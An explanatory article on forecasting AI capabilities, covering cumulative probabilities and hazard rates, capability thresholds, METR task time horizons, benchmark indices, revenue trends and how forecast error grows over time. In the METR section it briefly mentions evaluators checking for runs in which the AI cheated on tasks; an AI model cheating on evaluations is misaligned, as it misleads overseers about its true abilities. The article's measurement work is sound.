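# Forecasting AI capabilities over the next three to five years and over the long run

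## What does a probabilistic forecast of AI capabilities say?

AI capability forecasts are estimates of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at future dates. Survey teams, prediction platforms, research institutes and AI companies publish them, and officials and investors use them for planning. Nobody can name in advance the year in which a machine will first do a given kind of work, so most forecasters assign probabilities across a range of years or levels of ability. To interpret these forecasts, readers need to understand a few concepts from probability and know which event the numbers describe.

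### A level on a fixed date, or a date for a fixed level

One kind of forecast fixes a date and estimates how capable AI will be by then, with a range around the estimate. The AI Futures Project, which builds models of AI progress, invited readers in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* to predict that year's benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test tasks), company revenues, public opinion and gains in programmers' speed. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked further ahead in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI performs on text-based work tasks. AI's success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects that, if the trend persists, AI will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally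 sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

A forecast can instead fix a level of capability, called a threshold, and give a spread of dates for when AI will reach it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from autumn 2023 in which AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average over 1,714 answers was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues without major disruption. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Both methods produce points on the same kind of probability curve, even if people answer them differently in practice.

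For any ability that AI does not lose again, the two forms of question are tightly linked. AI has reached a threshold by a certain date exactly when its level on that date is at or above the threshold, so the two events have the same probability:

P(arrival by date t) = P(level on date t ≥ threshold)

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tracks the task time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, revised in October 2026, puts the best models at about three hours for 80% success in September 2026, with a recent doubling time of about four months. A working month is about 167 hours, just under six doublings away. If the four-month doubling time continues, the horizon will reach one working month in August 2028 and about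 two by the end of that year. If the doubling time instead returned to seven months, its value before 2024, the horizon would be about one working week at the end of 2028 and would reach a working month in early 2030. A forecaster who thinks these two paces equally likely, and considers no others, gives a 50% chance to month-long tasks by the end of 2028, whether the question is when models will reach that level or what level they will have reached by then.

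### Reading one distribution

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives the following chances that AI will have reached some threshold. The numbers are invented, but many real forecasts have a similar shape.

| By the end of | Cumulative probability | Added since the row above | Yearly chance in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 15 points | 7.8% |
| 2030 | 30% | 15 points | 9.3% |
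| 2035 | 50% | 20 points | 6.5% |
| 2050 | 75% | 25 points | 4.5% |
| 2100 | 90% | 15 points | 1.8% |

The *cumulative probability* is the chance that AI has reached the threshold by a given date, so it cannot fall as the date moves later. The *median year* is the year by which it reaches 50%, here 2035. This forecaster gives a 30% chance to arrival by 2030, within four years of the forecast, and only a 20% chance to arrival in the five years that end with the median. The chance of arrival after 2050 or never is 25%, which includes 10 points for after 2100 or never. The median is therefore not a prediction that the event will happen in or around 2035.

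The *80% interval* runs from the 10% point to the 90% point, which is 2100. The table does not list the 10% point, but it falls in the spring of 2028 if the risk is even through 2027 and 2028. The interval extends nearly eight years before the median and sixty-five years after it. Real forecasts can be just as lopsided. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 as the 10%, 50% and 90% points for the full automation of coding at an AI company.

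*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends reporting two points on the curve, because the median alone leaves out much of the forecast. Its summary of the 2023 survey, which pools the questions about tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It also separates the uncertainty within a typical expert's forecast from the disagreement among experts. The 20% figure for 2048 does not show this disagreement, as the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60%.

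The *yearly chance*, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the probability of arrival in a given year if the event has not happened before. At the end of 2030 the invented forecast leaves a 70% chance that the threshold still lies ahead, and at the end of 2035 it leaves 50%. The fraction that survives those five years is 50/70, or 0.714. If each year carries the same chance h, then

(1 − h)⁵ = 0.714, so 1 − h = 0.935 and h = 6.5%.

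For 2035 to 2050 the equation is (1 − h)¹⁵ = 25/50, which gives about 4.5% a year. Dividing the 20 points between 2030 and 2035 by five gives 4% a year, which is too low because it averages over all possible futures, including those in which AI reached the threshold before 2031.

A forecaster whose yearly chance falls from 6.5% to 4.5% and then to 1.8% believes that arrival becomes less likely in any given year once the near future has passed without it. Reasons for expecting a decline include limits on the supply of chips, electricity and researchers. If the yearly chance stayed at 6.5% after 2035, the total chance of arrival would reach 82% by 2050 and 99% by 2100. Yearly chances can also be calculated from published forecasts. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported Brendan Halstead's estimate of a 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035,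 which implies a yearly chance of about 13% between those dates.

A forecast can also change just because time passes. If 2030 ends without arrival and the forecaster learns nothing else, they drop the 30% probability they had placed on dates up to then and rescale the remaining 70% to 100%. This moves the median from 2035 to about 2043. A new edition of a forecast can therefore have a later median even if the forecaster hasn't changed any view about how AI progress works.

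A *conditional forecast* holds only under a stated assumption. The invented 50% by 2035 might combine a 60% chance if nobody deliberately slows AI development with a 20% chance if somebody does. If the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance of no slowdown, the overall figure is 50%: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%. A reader who compares one person's conditional 60% with another's unconditional 50% may therefore see a disagreement where none exists. Halstead's figures are conditional. Some members of the AI Futures Project had already been assuming no government intervention, although the group's supplementary materials implied they were not. In summer 2026, the group decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

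The probability in a forecast can depend heavily on its assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median probability of 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects.

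### The thresholds

Forecasts of "human-level AI" can refer to very different achievements. The main thresholds, in rough order of difficulty, are these:

| Threshold | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A model achieves a stated result on a fixed test, such as completing day-long software tasks half the time |
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
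| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely wholly on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI can do nearly all cognitive work at human level or above |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI equals or surpasses the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines working without human help can do every task to a higher standard and at lower cost than people |
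| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans |

The superhuman AI researcher differs from the automated coder in having research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. AGI is the most loosely defined term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight related definitions, ranging from performing most economically valuable work to causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project avoids some of this vagueness by setting a concrete test for top-expert-dominating AI. The system must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three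 months to prepare.

The last two thresholds cover physical as well as mental work. They look almost identical, but survey respondents date them decades apart, partly because of how the questions define them.

If reaching a harder threshold means that AI has also reached an easier one, the harder threshold cannot be more likely to be reached by a given date. Someone who gives automated coding a 40% chance by 2030 cannot consistently give AGI 50% by then. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, is hard to place in the list because it requires more mental ability than top-expert-dominating AI but could arrive before robots can do every manual job.

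As of December 2026, AI has saturated many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025 and has automated a substantial part of coding. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test in September, and AI systems have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. According to 80,000 Hours, leading models complete software tasks of more than sixteen hours about half the time. They are weaker at work with unclear goals or a lot of context. In the AI Futures Project's summer update, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programmers at AI companies about twice as fast. He associates an automated coder with a twentyfold speed-up.

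### Capability, deployment and economic effect

A capability can exist inside one company long before it changes anyone's job. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability's first existence, its deployment in widely used products and workflows, and its measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the delay with electricity may be a poor guide to the delay with AI.

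Most of the thresholds above concern capability alone. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For individual tasks, they counted an ability as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build it within a year, whether or not it chose to. The automated coder threshold is closer to a test of use, because it depends on what a company would give up.

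In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts of AI capabilities and forecasts of economic growth are only loosely related. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, and told respondents to ignore delays in adoption when judging which would occur. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in a typical official or private medium-run forecast. Even assuming rapid progress, economists forecast growth of 3.5% by 2050. The experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was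 mostly about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less about how fast AI would improve, so even a good forecast of capabilities would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

Employment may be changing slowly because AI is not yet capable enough, so slow change does not prove that firms have yet to adopt a capable technology. 80,000 Hours argues that AI's unreliability at long and messy tasks is enough to explain why it still cannot do most jobs, even before considering legal requirements and delays in adoption.

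### Why forecasters can treat the next three to five years separately

Three to five years from December 2026 is 2029 to 2031. Forecasters can start from measured trends over that period. As a rule of thumb, the AI Futures Project expects a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The record of task time horizons begins with models from 2019, so this rule supports extrapolating the trend for several years but not for thirty.

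Much of the equipment is also under construction or on order. 80,000 Hours reports that companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on computing clusters and are on track to at least triple the computation available for training each year until 2028. Plans for the later part of the window are less firm, so the boundary between the near term and the long run is gradual.

The outcomes of near-term forecasts are also known soon enough for people to learn from them. A single event cannot show that a 30% forecast was wrong, but if a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of many separate events, about three in ten should happen, and a few years are enough to collect such a record. Sometimes a forecast looks wrong much sooner. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that the prediction they published in mid-January for the year's task time horizon on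 software already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

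## How are AI capabilities forecast three to five years ahead?

Forecasts for the next three to five years rely mainly on trend extrapolation, which assumes that a quantity that has changed steadily for some time will keep changing in the same way. One of the fuller examples is *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI progress. As its baseline, Epoch AI looks at how fast something has grown and why, and expects the growth to continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop.

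### From past scores to a projection

The forecaster chooses a measure and finds a scale on which its past growth is close to a straight line. They then estimate the growth rate, extend the line to the target date and put an uncertainty interval around the result.

Much depends on the scale. If a quantity multiplies by about the same factor every year, as the computation used to train AI has done, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Benchmark percentages need a different treatment because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A common solution is to convert them to log-odds, where p is the share of questions a model gets right:

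log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%. The odds of a correct answer roughly double in both cases, from 1:49 to 1:24 and from 1:9 to 1:4, and the log-odds rise by 0.71 and 0.81. On a chart of plain percentages, the first rise looks five times smaller than the second and is easy to dismiss. If the best score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in a year, extending that trend in a straight line for four more years gives 12% using percentages and 42% using log-odds.

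Near the top of the range, extrapolating plain percentages misleads in the opposite direction. Mertens and colleagues found success rates of about 60% in 2024 and about 70% in 2025. A straight line through those two points passes 100% in 2029. A straight line through the same points in log-odds reaches about 93% in the third quarter of 2030, within the paper's projected range for that year.

### METR's task time horizon

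A percentage on a test has no obvious meaning outside the test. METR tried to fix this by measuring AI against how long people take to do the same tasks, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

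The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR checks for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success at every task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. Neither figure is the time the AI spends working. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

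OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes. If the probability of success is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, these two points determine the curve. Each doubling of task length then divides the odds of success by about 1.8, so GPT-5 would have roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many very short tasks and a few broken ones could change the result substantially.

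A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original data, for models from 2019 to early 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, but the data showed no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would have greatly changed the estimated plateau.

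Progress since then has been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, still gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and only 89 since 2024. On the older tasks, the figure since 2024 was 109 days. The recent pace is therefore somewhat uncertain, which the common summary that the doubling time fell from seven months to four leaves out. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at seven months.

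METR published its newest results in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

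Other analyses support METR's estimate of the doubling time more than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, close to METR's. However, it estimates a horizon of 38 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with METR's estimate of about 12 hours.

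Successive doublings of the time horizon may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It finds that on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the speed-up since 2023 could come from models crossing this easier range, but probably not all of it. In METR's revised estimates, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.7 months entirely above that range, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later.

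### From three hours to a month of work

80,000 Hours gives a time horizon of three hours at 80% success for September 2026. A working month of 167 hours is log₂(167 / 3) = 5.8 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 9.4. The table shows when models would reach each target at four different doubling rates.

| Doubling time | Basis for the rate | One working month, at 80% | One working year, at 80% |
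|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | June 2028 | Summer 2029 |
| 4 months | Progress since 2024, rounded | August 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 4.6 months | 80% horizons alone, August 2025 to September 2026 | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 7 months | Trend before 2024 | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |

The 4.6-month doubling time is based on the rise from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes to the three hours of September 2026, which is 2.8 doublings in 13 months. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, and the new tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If they would have raised its 80% horizon as much, the doubling time was closer to six months, and the 80% horizon would reach a working month in mid-2029. METR regards the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, so this may be noise, but it is a reason not to treat August 2028 as a shared central estimate.

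An error in the starting point changes the forecast date less than an error in the rate. If the true 80% horizon in September 2026 was 2.3 times longer or shorter than three hours, the date moves by about five months (1.2 doublings at four months each). Changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves the date by seventeen months.

The forecast also depends on the chosen success rate. METR's headline figures usually refer to 50% success. If the working week in its latest results does too, month-long tasks at 50% success are about two doublings away, which would be the middle of 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling. Month-long tasks at 80% success would come about a year later.

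Forecasters usually think in multiples of the central estimate when they add an interval to such a projection. At the start of 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes raising the median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile near 15 hours and an 80th percentile near 40. The 80th percentile is about 1.7 times the median, and the median is 1.6 times the 20th percentile, so the range is nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The forecast soon looked too low, even though it allowed for faster progress.

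How long the four-month pace can last is a matter of judgement. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, a pace that began in 2024 should last until roughly the end of 2029, which is long enough to reach month-long tasks and barely long enough to reach year-long ones.

### A combined index of benchmarks

Forecasters can avoid depending on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts benchmark results on a single scale, so that models can be compared over time even when no one test suits them all. Epoch AI, which produces the index, reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend.

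The index already rises in a nearly straight line, so it can be extrapolated by simple addition. Adding 14 points a year to the November 2026 record of 174 gives 216 in November 2029 and 244 in November 2031. Starting from the trend line instead of the record would lower both figures a little.

The rate may be changing, however. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic. The report found that the company's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the best score in the industry rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, it would reach 258 by November 2029.

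It is much harder to say what AI with a score of 216 could do in practice. The 42-point rise from 174 to 216 is about 1.4 times the gain that the trend implies for the period since September 2024, during which reasoning models and useful coding agents arrived. That comparison gives some sense of the rise's size, but not of which specific tasks AI will be able to do.

### Revenue

80,000 Hours calls revenue the hardest measure to game, because companies will not keep paying for AI that does not benefit them. Frontier AI revenue was about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026 and had grown more than threefold a year for over four years. If it then tripled every year, it would grow 100-fold in 4.2 years and reach $10 trillion around the end of 2030, which is somewhat under a tenth of the world's current annual output. The charity argues that systems earning that much would probably be close to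 AGI, which it defines here as AI that can do most remote work tasks.

Revenue growth has sped up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in 2026 up to the end of September. If it stayed at 5.5-fold, revenue would reach $10 trillion in mid-2029. Three more years at that rate would be remarkable for an industry of this size, and 80,000 Hours accepts that growth will slow if capabilities stop improving. Growth could also accelerate, because companies can adopt AI more easily as it becomes a closer substitute for a worker, and because a small gain in ability can open up a much wider range of tasks.

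Revenue reflects prices, competition and the speed of adoption as well as capability. It could fall behind if cheap open models undercut the leading companies, even while the technology kept improving. Revenue is therefore indirect evidence of what AI can do, though it has the advantage of coming from real work.

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

*AI in 2030* begins with the resources used to develop AI. The computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Extending fourfold growth for five years, the report projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the training computation of the leading models of 2025. The clusters needed would cost around $200 billion, close to 1% of the United States' annual output, and draw gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI examined investment, data, chips and power and found no compelling reason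 for the growth to stop before 2030, though supply bottlenecks, regulation or a change in investor sentiment could slow it.

80,000 Hours makes a similar projection for effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. With computation growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If that trend continues, by around 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. That is the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and GPT-2 could barely keep to a topic for a few paragraphs.

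Epoch AI predicts capabilities from growth in computation by extrapolating from past results. Once models begin to make real progress on a task as they grow, their performance tends to keep improving predictably. Extending this pattern on existing benchmarks suggests that by 2030 AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols in biology. Physical work moves more slowly. Almost any drug that regulators approve by 2030 is already in development, so AI is unlikely to have contributed to many approved drugs by then.

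Epoch AI offers this as a minimum, and declines to extrapolate a date for AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. Current tests may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and where models have made no progress there is no trend to extend. The report's example was proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help. AI systems did this many times in 2026, so the earlier lack of progress did not mean the ability was far off.

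### When models outgrow the tests

A test stops being informative once models can complete nearly all of its tasks. METR warns that its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and leading models have already passed that length at 50% success. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, which its designers intended to remain too hard for AI, was saturated just over a year after its release.

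The measurements lose precision well before that limit. Cotra notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because so few tasks were hard enough to show where the model begins to fail. The statistical method also affects estimates more near the top of the measurable range. METR (2026) explains that correcting one modelling mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models' results changed less. This correction is small compared with a year's progress, but its uneven effect can change the apparent rate of progress.

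Evaluators have responded with harder tests. METR's November update includes tasks far longer than those in the old set, and Epoch AI has moved on to a collection of 50 unsolved mathematical problems. In September, it listed six of them as solved by AI. But timing people on tasks that last for weeks is slow and expensive. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that the times in the new set are mostly estimates too. If the estimates are too high or too low for the longest tasks in particular, both the fitted rate and the level will be wrong. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest human testers, which the published data cannot confirm or rule out.

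This problem affects the 80% horizon less. At three hours, it falls in a range where METR has plenty of tasks, so the worked example's starting point is more reliable than a 50% figure beyond the limit of the test. The example's end point, a month of work, is still far longer than anything METR's older tasks could confirm.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or its code. Their length is the time a new hire or freelancer would need, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a full day of an experienced employee's job. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program checked it.

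This is partly due to how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a program can check answers immediately, as in much of coding and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

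The November update also covers the other side of this divide. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to fit a reliable trend yet.

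Evidence from inside AI companies suggests a large gap between AI's time horizons on benchmarks and on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. According to Faisal's account of the figures, the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

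Those ratios overstate the problem with METR's own measurements because they depend on converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into task lengths, which gives about nine hours and six hours for the models in question. If we instead use the three hours that 80,000 Hours reports for the best models on METR's tasks, the gaps shrink to about 11 and 20 times. Naam also lists a criticism about impossible tasks, which has some merit. If nobody could complete a fifth of the requests that employees make, no model could complete more than 80% of them.

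Even so, a gap of ten times or more changes the forecast. Suppose messiness lowers the starting point but doesn't change the growth rate. A horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 is 9.3 doublings short of a working month, so at four months per doubling AI would get there in late 2029 instead of August 2028. METR offers some support for this view, because it found similar exponential trends at very different levels in other domains. 80,000 Hours adds that progress on the messier tasks in METR's set has been about as fast as on the others. Naam disputes that the rates are equal. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. At seven months per doubling, AI would not reach a working month from the same starting point until early 2032. The OpenAI record covers only four months, though, and employees may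 hand over harder work as the tools get better, which would hide some of the improvement. Of the numbers that nobody has measured well, the rate of progress on messy work is probably the most important for forecasting practical ability by 2030.

### What a projected score leaves out

Even a correct projection may be a poor guide to what people will be able to do with AI, partly because jobs combine different tasks. If coding takes up half of a software engineer's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the same work takes 55% as long, so output rises only about 1.8-fold. Deciding what to build and coordinating with others still take as long as before, which limits the gain. On this view, AI could become superhuman at well-defined tasks and still remain a tool.

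Small gains in reliability at each step can also turn a nearly useless agent into a useful one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes twenty steps in a row only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

Forecasters therefore also judge what score would be enough for a given kind of work. 80,000 Hours suggests that a model able to do month-long tasks on METR's measure may be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and that companies could run millions of copies. Epoch AI prefers to ask how real jobs would change if AI solved the existing benchmarks, and to treat anything beyond that as a separate question.

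Such thresholds are easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought coding agents would take about another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never "felt this much behind as a programmer".

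## How does uncertainty grow as a forecast reaches further ahead?

Trend forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they reach. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a formula for how fast the errors should grow and tests it on the cost histories of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. It uses costs because they can be compared across technologies. The same statistics can describe any quantity that grows by a roughly constant factor each year, including METR's task time horizon.

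### A random walk with drift

Let y be the logarithm of the quantity. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks are independent, average out at zero and have a standard deviation of σ. Statisticians call this process a random walk with drift.

In a random walk, surprises have permanent effects, unlike in the straight-line fits of the previous section. Suppose a new model has twice the time horizon that the trend line predicted. A forecaster who trusts the line regards the extra doubling as temporary and barely changes the forecast for 2030. A forecaster using a random walk raises the forecast for every later date by one doubling. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range. It also explains errors in distant forecasts more believably,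 because if progress always returned to a fixed line and forecasters knew its slope, they could predict the level in twenty years as accurately as next year's.

To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift, which is the average yearly change over the past m years. The variance of the error is then

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, σ²τ, comes from accumulating shocks. Each future year adds an independent shock with variance σ², and because good and bad years partly cancel, the typical error grows only with the square root of time. The second term comes from error in the estimated rate, which is an average of m noisy yearly changes and so has variance σ²/m. The forecaster multiplies the same mistaken rate by τ, so this error grows in proportion to time. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so with five years of data, error in the rate becomes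 the larger source of error in forecasts more than five years ahead.

### An example in doublings

Suppose a capability measure doubles three times a year, σ is 0.8 doublings, and the forecaster has five years of data. The errors below are standard deviations. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the errors from the two sources, so it is smaller than their sum.

| Years ahead | Expected doublings | Error from shocks | Error from the rate | Total error | Total as years of progress |
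|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 45 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 2.1 |

An error of 6.2 doublings means the forecast level is wrong by a factor of about 70. That is about two years of progress at AI's rate of three doublings a year, but it would be about six years if the measure doubled only once a year.

The numbers in the example are invented but close to the measured ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether organisations will build software instead of buying it, estimated that METR's 50% time horizon had doubled every 129 days since 2023. The 95% interval was 102 to 154 days, or 3.6 to 2.4 doublings a year. The error in the example's estimated rate gives a similar 95% range of 2.3 to 3.7 doublings a year.

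Some published intervals are much narrower than the formula gives. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolated three years ahead to a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval spans about 3.5 doublings, while the formula, with the example's values, gives nearly seven at three years. The paper calls its extrapolation naive and warns that the trend may already have changed.

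### How the formula did on real technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting. Starting from a past date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this for every possible starting date gave 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, seemingly because the shocks are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so surprises cancel out less than they would in a pure random walk. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the observed errors well over most of the 20 years. At the longest distances, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the evidence for this bias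 was weak for forecasts less than about 12 years ahead.

Forecasters also have to estimate σ, and doing so from only five changes doubles the expected squared error again. With both corrections, the example's typical error at 15 years rises from 6.2 doublings to roughly 11, or just under four years of progress.

The noise could also be larger than 0.8 doublings. In the historical data, technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Extending that relationship to three doublings a year suggests a σ of 1.2 to 2.3 doublings, depending on the curve. With correlated shocks included, the error at 15 years would equal four to eight years of progress. This is a long extrapolation, since DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data, improved by about 1.2 doublings a year. METR's time horizons have also followed their trend more closely than a σ of 2.3 would suggest.

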